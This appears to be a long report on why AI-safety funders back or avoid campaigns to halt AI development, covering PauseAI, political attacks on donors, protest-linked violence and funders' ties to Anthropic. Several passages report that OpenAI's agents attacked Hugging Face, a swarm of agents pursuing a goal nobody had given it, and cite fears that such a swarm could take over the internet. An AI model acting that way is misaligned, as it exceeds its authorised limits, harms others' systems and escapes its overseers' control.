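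PauseAI responds that politicians take a risk by calling for a pause before it is respectable, and that the risk falls once thousands of voters have written to say they care. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, used to work in finance, where a fund manager who loses money usually keeps his clients if everyone else lost money too, but not if he lost it alone. A politician who speaks first also risks being wrong alone. PauseAI says the quality of the letters hardly matters, because expert briefers make the argument and the letters show how many people are committed to it.

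That is plausible, and it fits Saskia Bricmont's request for more public support. But PauseAI concedes that governments agreed to earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them. It argues that AI is different because companies and states have much more to gain by continuing. If so, a movement is more necessary, but it also faces much stronger opponents.

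Some of Karnofsky's readers thought that even a vocal minority could be enough. One compared AI to nuclear fission, which public opposition had made more trouble than it was worth. Another expected support to fall once people saw the cost, since a pause that covered hardware for more than ten years might effectively dismantle companies like Nvidia and hurt the stock market. They could both be right, because people often support a policy in a poll and then turn against it when they see what it costs. The cost would depend on what was banned, and a ban on the largest training runs would cost much less than a ban on making chips.

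### Could the movement drift?

Another objection that PauseAI lists among the strongest to its work is that a mass movement might drift from its purpose, polarise or turn against AI in general. Again, no large funder is known to have made this argument in public. The Open Philanthropy employee came close by saying that activists in this area sometimes overstated or simplified their claims.

Drift is a real possibility because people are easiest to recruit through their existing worries. PauseAI's second international campaign used fears about jobs to start a conversation about catastrophe. Someone who joins because of jobs might be satisfied with a law that protects jobs but lets AI development continue. PauseAI made its 2026 appeal in the post *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*. One commenter on the post welcomed a volunteer's focus on existential risk and said it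 was quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in the UK.

PauseAI's remedy is a federation in which national groups run their own work but must accept the same mission, public positions and code of conduct. The central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. When it made the appeal, it was still taking control of the groups' web domains and social media accounts. PauseAI organised the London march with groups concerned about present-day harms. It reports as an encouraging sign that, at the assembly afterwards, people who had come because of those harms reached the demand for a pause on their own.

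This objection is less serious for a funder than the risk of backlash. A donor can give for one year and stop if the groups change course, but stopping can't undo the damage if a political party or a profession has turned against AI safety.

### Would the money do more elsewhere?

Any grant to a campaign uses money that could have gone to research or quieter policy work. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) describes this trade-off in general terms, without mentioning halt campaigns. The funder expected to commit more than $1 billion to AI safety that year but still planned to turn down many proposals, even good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving.

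At that scale, a campaign would be unlikely to take much money from researchers. PauseAI's most ambitious plan, at $3.5 million a year, would be about a third of 1 percent of the total. Staff time, which Coefficient Giving said was its main constraint, is a better reason to refuse, because a small, contentious grant can take as much investigation and discussion as a large, uncontroversial one. But Coefficient Giving had also simplified its approvals, so a typical grant needed active agreement from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety. Staff who wanted to fund a campaign could presumably move quickly too.

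Open Philanthropy was willing to fund some advocacy. An employee there mentioned grants for policy work by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, and by the policy analyst Sam Hammond. The employee said both had a strong record of explaining policy to key audiences and a solid grasp of the technical problems. The employee was also excited about some advocacy that they thought Open Philanthropy should not fund, partly because its funding bar was higher and partly because it was sometimes the wrong funder.

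Dickens had a lower opinion of quiet work. He thought policy groups that worried a lot about their reputation had achieved poor results. He also believed polls had shown the public to be more receptive to extinction warnings than socially skilled people in the field had predicted. He used this to justify trusting his own judgement over theirs, though he admitted he knew little about policy.

As in Dickens's model, the case for research depends heavily on whether alignment can be solved in time. A campaign that appeals to someone pessimistic about alignment can seem mostly a backlash risk to a funder who expects researchers to succeed. Some of the disagreement over halt advocacy is therefore about alignment, and better evidence on protests wouldn't settle that part.

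### Why do some donors pay for campaigns?

Supporters' first argument is the size of the stakes. In the invented example, cutting the risk of everyone dying by 0.003 percentage points would save about 240,000 of the world's 8 billion people in expectation, at around $42 each. If there were a 40 percent chance that the campaign would raise the risk by the same amount instead, the cost would be about $208 each, still very cheap. But the same stakes make research look just as good a use of money, so they justify spending a lot on AI safety without showing that a campaign should get it.

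Neglect by other funders is a better reason for choosing campaigns in particular. The first few organisers in a country can start groups that wouldn't otherwise exist, whereas the best opportunities in a well-funded research field have usually been taken. This was an important part of Dickens's case for PauseAI US. The argument works only if funders neglected the campaigns because they were unfashionable or troublesome. If funders looked closely and found them harmful, the lack of money is a reason for caution.

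PauseAI also argues that donors have to pay for organisers before a crisis, because nobody can recruit and train them in a week. It thinks a treaty needs public support, agreement among experts, political will in several major powers and a technical plan that is ready to use. Some event must then end the inaction, and a movement has to turn the sudden attention into political pressure before that attention fades.

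The events of September 2026 fit the first half of this argument. An Anthropic employee resigned publicly with a warning, shortly after news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Berkowitz reported a surge of public and congressional outrage. PauseAI had predicted this kind of opening, and it came just before the group's money was due to run out.

The second half is less certain. Company leaders quickly proposed their own plan, and much of the discussion then turned to it. A stronger movement might have kept attention on a halt, but politicians might have listened mainly to insiders anyway, because the insiders knew what the systems could do.

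Supporters also say that calling a halt impossible helps to make it impossible. This argument holds when each side would stop if it expected the other to, because then pessimism alone can keep both racing. PauseAI thinks this describes the United States and China better than people assume. It notes that Chinese leaders called for AI safety oversight in 2024 and that China's safety framework added loss of control to its list of risks in 2025. It also acknowledges a reported Chinese plan to spend $295 billion on data centres. If either government would rather race whatever the other does, optimism won't be enough, and a treaty will need inspections and penalties to change each side's incentives.

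Elmore describes a smaller loop of the same kind in *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*. She writes that effective altruists stayed away from her protests and then cited the low turnout as a reason to dismiss a pause. This is a fair warning to funders, who can't treat a campaign's small size as independent evidence against it if they declined to fund a bigger one. She also suspects that effective altruists demand rigour to avoid thinking about whether a pause is right, but this is a claim about motives, and she doesn't aim it at any particular funder.

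### Is a halt outside serious politics?

Until Amodei's essay in September 2026, a funder could fairly say that no one running a leading AI company wanted an immediate slowdown. Amodei said he changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because in the Hugging Face attack a swarm of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given it. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

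His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Altman agreed on the need "to pace the frontier", according to Berkowitz. Two days later, the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank, published *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026), in which its experts assessed the commitments. The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks for tools to control the pace, now has 1,386 signatures.

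The investor Chamath Palihapitiya said the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race made things worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning it and asked whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

Slowing down had therefore become a respectable subject for politicians and executives, but a halt had not, at least among the companies. Amodei wrote in the first essay that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In the November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He said that authoritarian states must not build it first, that the benefits were great and that companies could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not build AI safely.

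Waiting periods alone would provide only a fraction of the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped in September would greatly reduce the risk. He proposed a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company couldn't use a much stronger new model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day wait by itself, which would cause a delay of about two weeks if companies kept it up throughout the period of rapid progress. Both estimates are very uncertain.

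The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to driving towards the Grand Canyon in thick fog and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day offer, he changed the slower speed from 50 to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). The comparison assumes that disaster is close ahead, and Amodei thinks careful engineers can find a way to avoid it.

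For funders, these events weaken the claim that anyone who asks for a slowdown will look foolish. They add little to the case that a halt is likely, since the most powerful supporter of slowing down has rejected a halt outright. They may also make a halt campaign harder to justify to a cautious donor, who can now back a milder policy that has industry support.

No large funder appears to have changed its position on halt campaigns in response to Amodei's essays. Coefficient Giving announced its expansion before the first essay, and Moskovitz's gift to MIRI came months earlier. But less than three months have passed since that essay, which is too short for a full round of grants to reflect any change. Some people close to the Survival and Flourishing Fund are openly dissatisfied with pacing. The AI Futures Project, the fund's largest recipient in 2025, wants AI research paused as soon as possible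 while the United States tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race, the group would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing. Mowshowitz, who has been one of the fund's recommenders, complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserted that AI would turn out well without really arguing for it.

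## How do reputation and political attack affect what funders will back?

Concern for their reputation probably makes large funders more reluctant to fund protest groups, but hardly any have said so. The only direct claim that a halt organisation lost funding for reputational reasons is a forum comment about SFF. The political and reputational pressures are much better documented. Politicians have attacked AI safety donors since late 2025, and two men who had some contact with halt groups have been accused of threats or violence.

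### What a grant ties together

If a protester threatens someone, reporters will look up who funded the protest. Officials may then become less willing to meet that funder's other grantees, even if those grantees only write reports about chips. A funder with many policy grantees therefore has more to lose than one with none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a $200,000 grant to a protest group would do as much good as $600,000 given to a funder's usual grantees. Moving the money would gain $400,000 worth of good. But the grant also carries a 10 percent chance of a scandal that would make the funder's policy grantees 5 percent less effective, so the expected loss is 0.5 percent of the funder's policy spending. For someone who gives $100,000 to other policy groups, the expected loss is $500, and they should make the grant. For a funder with $80 million in policy grants, it is $400,000,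 which cancels the gain.

The example counts only the harm that the grant itself would cause. Officials who lump all AI safety groups together would react to a scandal at a protest group whoever had paid for it, so a funder that refuses the grant avoids only the extra damage from having its own name attached. That could be much less than 5 percent. The effect might even be positive, since a confrontational group can make moderate ones look reasonable. Scholars of social movements call this the radical flank effect. A commenter who raised it in the debate over PauseAI US said that most of those scholars think it works, but that he didn't have a high opinion of the field's standards.

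How much a funder worries about reputation and political attack also depends on where it thinks progress comes from. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, the Open Philanthropy grantmaker lukeprog credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people who had worked behind the scenes for years on policies such as export controls and the EU's code of practice for AI. In this view, public argument might be necessary, but it was a small part of the work. A funder who believes this will want to protect those people's access to officials.

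Reputation affects giving in other areas of philanthropy. About a quarter of individual giving in the United States passes through donor-advised funds, accounts at a sponsoring charity from which donors recommend gifts. Simani (2026), in *Wall Street’s Nonprofits Use Selective, Opaque Logic to Defund Charities*, found that sponsors connected to big financial firms cut charities off with little or no explanation. A former general counsel of Vanguard Charitable, one of these sponsors, said they did so to protect their own brands. Sponsors stopped gifts to the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, after the Justice Department charged it with fraud. A hostile government could therefore lead sponsors to block gifts that donors still wanted to make to a charity campaigning to halt AI development, although no sponsor is known to have cut off such a charity.

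In the clearest case from AI politics, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, withdrew a $25 million donation to Leading the Future, a committee that opposes AI regulation, after a backlash from OpenAI's staff. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages. Ron Conway, another of the committee's donors, regretted giving to it, according to an aide quoted by Politico. Brockman gave way to colleagues rather than political opponents. If safety funders are similar, a complaint from a trusted grantee will matter more to them than an insult from a politician.

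### The attacks on donors

In November 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of manufacturing public distrust of AI with $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires, including Moskovitz. The $1 billion figure came from Weiss-Blatt. According to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Sacks cited as evidence of the effect a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents, but only 39 percent of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

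The spending is well documented, but its effect isn't. China and the United States differ in too many ways for the poll to show that donors caused the gap. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, also pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while these donors mainly pay groups to discuss other fears.

Open Philanthropy replied that technology had drastically improved human well-being and that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and realise its benefits. Four days before Roytburg's article, its newsletter had already highlighted two posts by its leaders on why it funded both kinds of work (Open Philanthropy, 2025). A grant to PauseAI would have made this description of its work harder to defend, but nobody at Open Philanthropy is known to have given this as a reason for not making one.

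The second wave of attacks came in September 2026, after Altman and Amodei had warned about the pace of AI. The Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using sanctimonious rhetoric to strong-arm the military. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology dangerous. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) confirmed that many effective altruists had gone to work at the leading AI companies, and cited a 2024 survey in which 70 percent of effective altruists leaned left. That makes the movement an easy target for a Republican administration, but it doesn't show that it is dangerous.

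These officials were attacking a movement, so no funder had a specific charge to answer. Critics of the administration called the attacks a distraction from the public's growing concern about AI. The attacks don't seem to have reduced that concern. In a recent Politico poll, 63 percent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But the attacks might still frighten a think tank that needs meetings at the Pentagon, along with its donors.

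A third, more detailed attack came in October 2026, when Wang alleged in the Stanford Review that effective altruists had exploited the Hugging Face attack, an Anthropic employee's resignation and the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* to win support for a slowdown. Wang traced the people and funding behind the two non-profits that had helped with the letter. Page Hedley, a leader of one of them, Guidelight AI Standards, had used the effective altruism forum since 2015 and had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from Sam Bankman-Fried's fund. Hedley also advised a forecasting institute that gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. The other non-profit, Encode AI, listed SFF among its supporters.

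These ties show that some of the people involved came from the same circles and shared donors, but not that anyone planned the campaign in advance. Wang's own timeline also fits a quick reaction to alarming news. OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 21 July, two members of Congress introduced bills on 23 July, and the letter appeared on 28 July. The non-profits' help was not a secret, since Wang quotes an acknowledgement of it. Neither Coefficient Giving nor SFF is known to have replied.

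Still, Wang's article shows that a critic can present even a forecasting institute's funding as evidence of a conspiracy to slow AI. A grant to a group that openly wants to stop AI would be much easier to present that way.

### The dispute over PauseAI US

Donors have also worried about how halt groups behave, and most of the complaints concern Holly Elmore's posts on social media. Several people in AI safety objected to her attacks on individuals, and one said she had compared him to a defender of slavery. She had also argued for something like the Nuremberg trials for people at AI companies. In the comments on *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, some readers thought this was close to a call for violence, because the Nuremberg court executed people for crimes that no law had defined when they committed them. Others replied that societies use fair trials in place of violence.

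When PauseAI appealed for money in June 2026, it tried to distance itself from PauseAI US, which it described as a distinct entity with a different leadership and approach. One commenter on *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* thought that only a change of name would stop each group's behaviour from affecting the other's reputation. Another wanted PauseAI to be more candid about how the two had developed together, especially while it was asking for funds. PauseAI said it would explain that history later.

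The second critic would not donate to PauseAI US while Elmore was associated with it, or to PauseAI while it shared the name and described the history so incompletely. But a reader with money in a donor-advised fund liked many of Elmore's posts, particularly for their independence from effective altruism. One commenter said Elmore defends confrontation partly by arguing that it attracts donations and recruits. Her style may therefore put off institutions but appeal to some individuals, which would change who funds PauseAI US without necessarily reducing how much it raises.

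PauseAI later withdrew its endorsement of PauseAI US's leaders, saying that attacking people's character conflicted with its commitment to nonviolence. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that if he were in PauseAI's position, he would be frantic to cut ties and would probably change the group's name to do it. He wants a halt at least as much as either group does, so hostility to the cause can't be the only reason people are wary of PauseAI US.

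Some of the risk comes from having too few staff. After an earlier protest, Elmore had to correct a mistaken description of it, and a critic wanted the effective altruism community to have ways to prevent such "unilateral action". In *Holly Elmore's Shortform*, she called the description an unfortunate mistake that she had tried hard to fix. She said she was still handling media communications without paid help and planned to have her first employee check everything. Funders that reject a small group because of its mistakes may be withholding the money it needs to hire someone to catch them.

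### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after receiving what it took to be a threat from Sam Kirchner, a cofounder of Stop AI. A caller had told police that Kirchner was threatening to hurt people near the company's offices. OpenAI's security team wrote later that day that there was no sign of an active threat, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. Kirchner had disappeared and was still missing in April 2026.

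Stop AI said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a member who refused him access to its funds. It said it had kept the money from him, expelled him, and warned the police and the major AI companies. PauseAI US said it had not worked with Stop AI since that group was founded, and that Stop AI's founders had started it because PauseAI's leaders refused to let them take illegal action. It acknowledged one joint protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before he cofounded Stop AI. PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign an agreement to follow the law and checks protest signs for anything that suggests violence, such as a picture of blood.

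A more serious attack followed on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas who is also accused of trying to break into OpenAI's headquarters and threatening to burn it. He faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm (Department of Justice, *Texas man faces multiple federal charges*). In May he pleaded not guilty in state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (AP, *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty*). His lawyers said he had been having an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime at best" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, 2026).

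Moreno-Gama was not a member of any halt group, but he had used their online forums. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says he posted 34 messages on the group's public chat server in about two years. It says none explicitly called for violence, though moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages as part of the ban, but stopped when PauseAI realised investigators might need them. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when told it would.

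Some Silicon Valley figures blamed AI's critics for the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Weiss-Blatt told Fortune that talk of imminent extinction could radicalise anxious young people even without a call for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, distinguished violent extremists from groups that want regulation or a pause, and thought ignoring those groups' concerns could make extremism worse. Two cases are too few to settle this, and Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found no clear trend of AI-related violence at the time. Even without a trend, one more attack by somebody closer to a grantee could cause the kind of scandal a cautious funder fears.

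### Have funders acted on any of this?

A commenter on PauseAI's split from PauseAI US wrote that SFF had blocked all funding for advocacy and for anything resembling "calls for violence". That supposedly included jokes in which a fictional character advocates violence. The commenter said SFF had more or less told PauseAI that it couldn't be funded for this reason. If so, concern about violent language has directly cost PauseAI money.

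Neither the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) nor PauseAI is known to have confirmed the claim, and part of it looks too broad. In its 2026 rules, SFF invited applications for policy advocacy on climate change and legislative advocacy for animals, so it has not banned advocacy on every subject. In 2025 it also recommended money for MIRI and for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. SFF might have adopted a rule about AI advocacy since then, or the commenter might have meant only grassroots campaigns. When SFF publishes its 2026 recommendations, whether they include groups that lobby on AI will help to show which explanation is right.

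The same commenter suspected that PauseAI had come to treat criticism of people's character as a breach of nonviolence because it feared upsetting big funders. That is a guess about motive, but reputation can matter in this way even if no funder refuses a grant, because a group that is about to run out of money may change what it says to suit what it thinks donors want.

There is even less evidence about Coefficient Giving. One employee mentioned an adversarial environment as a reason for explaining little in public, not for refusing grants. Moskovitz denied in 2024 that his cuts came down to a fear of bad publicity.

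Some donors seem able to tolerate a lot of political and reputational pressure. Sacks named Moskovitz as one of the billionaires behind the supposed plot in November 2025, and within a few months Moskovitz let MIRI announce his $10 million gift. The Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Fortune. On the day of the firebombing, the institute's head condemned it as "despicable and utterly indefensible" (Future of Life Institute's *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026)). The institute's grant page for PauseAI US is dated the following month, so although it may have decided on the grant before the attack, it evidently didn't withdraw it. In electoral politics, where the attacks on the safety movement have been fiercest, Hashim and Irwin counted several million dollars in new donations and spending by pro-safety committees in mid-October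 alone.

Supporters of halt advocacy can also argue that caution has done little to protect the big funders from attack. Open Philanthropy was not known to be funding any halt organisation when Sacks attacked, yet Weiss-Blatt singled it out as by far the largest donor behind the movement.

That argument is strong for Sacks and the Stanford Review, but weaker for the people a large funder most needs to keep on good terms with, such as congressional staff, company safety teams and its own grantees. These people can tell a think tank from a protest and may care which one a funder supports. Open Philanthropy could truthfully call its work nonpartisan and thoughtful when Fortune asked. If it had funded PauseAI US, it would also have had to answer for Elmore's posts.

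## Can money made from AI companies pay for a campaign to halt them?

Some money made from AI companies has probably already paid for campaigns to halt them. Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz both invested early in Anthropic, and both have since given to organisations that campaign for a halt. A donor can therefore own part of an AI company and fund people who want to shut it down, though ownership could make a donor more reluctant. Much more such money is coming from Anthropic's founders and employees, few of whom have said publicly what they think of halt campaigns.

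### The accusation

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, wrote in a forum comment that she had many funders, including the Future of Life Institute and SFF, but that Open Philanthropy was the exception and had given her the runaround because it wants Anthropic to win. She was answering someone who had taken her group's fundraising trouble as a sign that the main funders weren't keen on it.

Her comment implies that she at least discussed money with Open Philanthropy, but she gave no details of what its staff told her, and nobody there is known to have replied. The person she was answering made the fair point that a group gets nothing whether a funder strongly opposes it or thinks it falls just short of the funding bar.

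A stronger version of the charge, which doesn't depend on Elmore's experience, is that the funding arrangement could favour work Anthropic can accept even if everyone involved is honest. Open Philanthropy's main donors owned part of Anthropic, and a halt would prevent the company from training the models it hopes to sell next. The same donors pay for much of the research and policy work on whether AI companies are dangerous. Some of the people who recommend their grants have had friends or a spouse at Anthropic, or later went to work there.

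The forum essay *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* argues that safety groups that depend on wealth from Anthropic may become less able to call for limits on the company, however well it is behaving. (EA is effective altruism, and Moloch is a nickname for a system with bad results that nobody intended.) The essay compares this to a drug company funding the institute that evaluates its drugs. The institute becomes less able to conclude that a drug doesn't work, even if the drugs are good and the researchers honest. Among safety groups, the effect would be hard to detect because the evidence would be reports that nobody wrote and grants that nobody proposed.

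Kevin Bass, a critic of Anthropic, alleged in a September 2026 social media post that Good Ventures held more than $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares, and that this money paid for alarm about AI and for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models (Bass, 2026). Bass thinks the shares lead funders to pay for too much alarm, rather than too little, as Elmore thinks. They could both be right if the funders wanted enough fear to bring in regulation but not enough to stop the companies. A funder with that aim would have no reason to pay for a halt campaign, so grants to halt organisations are a reasonable test of the theory.

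### Ties between the funders and Anthropic

Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and served as a non-voting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reposts a New York Times report, published the day the company went public, on his stake. He and Cari Tuna moved the shares, now worth billions of dollars, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

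If Bass is right, that nonprofit is Good Ventures, but nobody has confirmed it. The foundation had $7.94 billion in total assets in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, but that was before the transfer, so the figure can't show whether it holds the shares. If it does, a fall in their price would leave less money for the grants that Coefficient Giving recommends. The transfer would then have removed the couple's personal interest in Anthropic's success while giving their grantees a larger one.

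Like Tallinn, Sam Bankman-Fried was a safety donor who invested in Anthropic. His exchange, FTX, put in $500 million. FTX's stake sold for $884 million in 2024, and the proceeds went towards repaying its customers, according to Fortune (2025).

Open Philanthropy's personal links to Anthropic are just as close. Dario Amodei advised Open Philanthropy on its first grant to MIRI, five years before he cofounded Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and Anthropic had hired him by February 2025. When forum readers asked Karnofsky about this conflict of interest in 2023, he said he didn't mean to dismiss it or deny that it affected his views. He objected only to people inferring his position on a particular issue from his marriage.

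Joe Carlsmith followed him in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he had led a team that studied how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) wrote that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI. Berger told Smith that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit side of Anthropic's main rival, had also hired Jacob Trefethen from Coefficient Giving to run its work on AI for treating disease.

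The public summary of Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* acknowledges that many of the funder's team have close ties to organisations and communities that benefit from its grants. It says these ties provide useful context as well as creating conflicts, which the funder wants to handle openly and fairly. The usual remedy is to keep a conflicted person out of the decision. This works well when a grantmaker's friend applies for money, but less well when the conflict involves Anthropic, which isn't the applicant. A grantmaker married to an Anthropic employee might see no conflict in a proposal from PauseAI US, even though it could affect the household's wealth more than most proposals would.

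### How do the investors behave?

Tallinn is the best comparison because he also invested early in Anthropic and gives on a large scale. His money has reached both MIRI and PauseAI US. The sums were a small part of his giving, but they show that a stake in Anthropic does not by itself stop a donor from funding halt advocacy.

Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI also suggests that he is not trying to protect Anthropic's share price. So does his statement to the New York Times that AI was moving too fast and that "Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down and stop racing." The statement appeared on the day investors were deciding what Anthropic was worth, when an investor trying to protect the share price would probably have kept quiet.

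These cases are limited evidence about Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz made both the gift and the statement after he had given up any personal profit from the shares. If Elmore's dealings with Open Philanthropy came before early 2025, they took place while Moskovitz still owned the shares. The MIRI gift also seems to have been his own decision, not the staff's. And he asked for a slowdown, which Amodei also says he wants.

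The funding of the two PauseAI groups fits Elmore's suspicion fairly well. Their largest known institutional supporter, the Future of Life Institute, got most of its money from cryptocurrency rather than AI shares. But the institute was also campaigning for a pause itself, so it might have backed them wherever its money came from. With so few large donors, nobody can separate the effect of owning AI shares from the effect of each donor's beliefs.

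The financial motive is also weaker than the size of the stake suggests. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that $10 million spent on a campaign raises the chance of a halt by 0.03 percentage points, so that a $1 million grant raises it by 0.003 points, and that a halt would cut the value of AI shares by 80 percent. A foundation with $7 billion of these shares, a little less than Bass alleges, would lose $5.6 billion in a halt. The expected loss from making the grant is 0.00003 × $5.6 billion, or $168,000. A donor willing to give away $1 million is unlikely to be deterred by an expected loss of another $168,000.

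Funders' beliefs about AI safety explain their grants better than greed does, though either could produce the same pattern. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the safety problems are hard but within reach of the company's methods, and that things look grim to someone who thinks the problems go well beyond that. A donor with the first view might buy Anthropic shares because a careful company at the front of the field seemed the best hope, and might turn down a halt campaign for the same reason. "They want Anthropic to win" could then accurately describe a funder who would have made the same decision without owning any shares.

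The conflict of interest can still do harm. People who have invested in a company, advised it or married someone who works there have many reasons to keep believing in it, and they hear its side of every argument from people they trust. Open Philanthropy had doubts about MIRI's research and manner in 2016, before Anthropic existed, so the stake in Anthropic can't have caused those doubts. Only Open Philanthropy's records of rejected proposals could show whether the stake later made its staff less willing to reconsider. Naming the nonprofit that holds the shares would be an easier first step, and would at least let grantees know whose fortunes they depend on.

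### The money from Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its first public shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November 2026. Large gifts to charity should follow, but their size depends on a volatile share price. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) described three separate sources of money. The first is a Public Benefit Fund, a company that Anthropic wholly owns and has given 5 percent of its shares. The second is a scheme for donating shares, which about half of Anthropic's employees have joined and in which the company matches donations. The third is a pledge by the seven founders to give away 80 percent of their holdings.

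| Source | Estimated value | When the money can move | Who chooses the recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable announced | A fund that Anthropic owns |
| Employees' pledges and the company's match | $76 billion at $95 a share | Mostly from spring 2027 | Largely the employees, through donor-advised funds |
| Founders' pledges | $112 billion at $83 a share | Some after about 180 days, the rest within a year of listing | The founders |

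The founders' $112 billion is the least certain of these sums. Anthropic called the pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its listing documents, so nobody could enforce them. The other two sums are further along, and TechCrunch estimated them at $156 billion together when the shares were trading at about $95. They were worth $144 billion at the 23 November closing price of $87.64, and would be worth about $136 billion at the $83 offer price. The Public Benefit Fund can grow faster than the share price, because Anthropic's board may add another 2 percent of the company each time its value rises by half.

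Yearly giving will be much lower than these totals. Berger told Smith that wealth from AI would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, which he compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan pointed out that this was a modelled projection that depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public. OpenAI has since delayed its listing. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure in May, at least $37 billion a year. Pollard also quoted Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, who thinks few technology executives have managed to give away most of their fortunes.

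One thousandth of this $40 billion would greatly increase funding for halt advocacy. It comes to $40 million, almost five times the $8.4 million a year that MIRI and the PauseAI groups account for on a narrow count. Even modest gifts from employees could be important, because Anthropic gives three shares for every one that a longer-serving employee pledges. If the match goes wherever the employee chooses, someone who pledged $50,000 of stock could send PauseAI US $200,000, including $150,000 from Anthropic. That would equal the Future of Life Institute's grant.

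### Would these donors pay for a halt?

The Public Benefit Fund almost certainly won't pay for a campaign to halt AI companies. Anthropic controls it, and Amodei has called stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. Anthropic's political spending supports this prediction. In 2026 the company gave $40 million to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards, but it is not known to have given anything to a group that wants it to stop developing AI.

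The founders decide on their own gifts, but they have more to lose than Moskovitz did. Each holds more than $20 billion in shares, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Under the same assumptions as before, a $1 million grant to a halt campaign would cost each of them another $480,000 in expectation, though most of that would come out of money they have promised to give away. They have also spent five years trying to prove that a company can build AI carefully and still make money, and paying for a campaign that opposes this as reckless would mean doubting that work.

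The employees are harder to predict. About 5,300 of them hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, found that most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism. People who joined early presumably hold more stock and get the better match, so the employees with the most to give may also be the ones most worried about AI. But they have chosen to stay at Anthropic, which suggests that most of them would rather try to make AI safer from inside a lab than halt its development.

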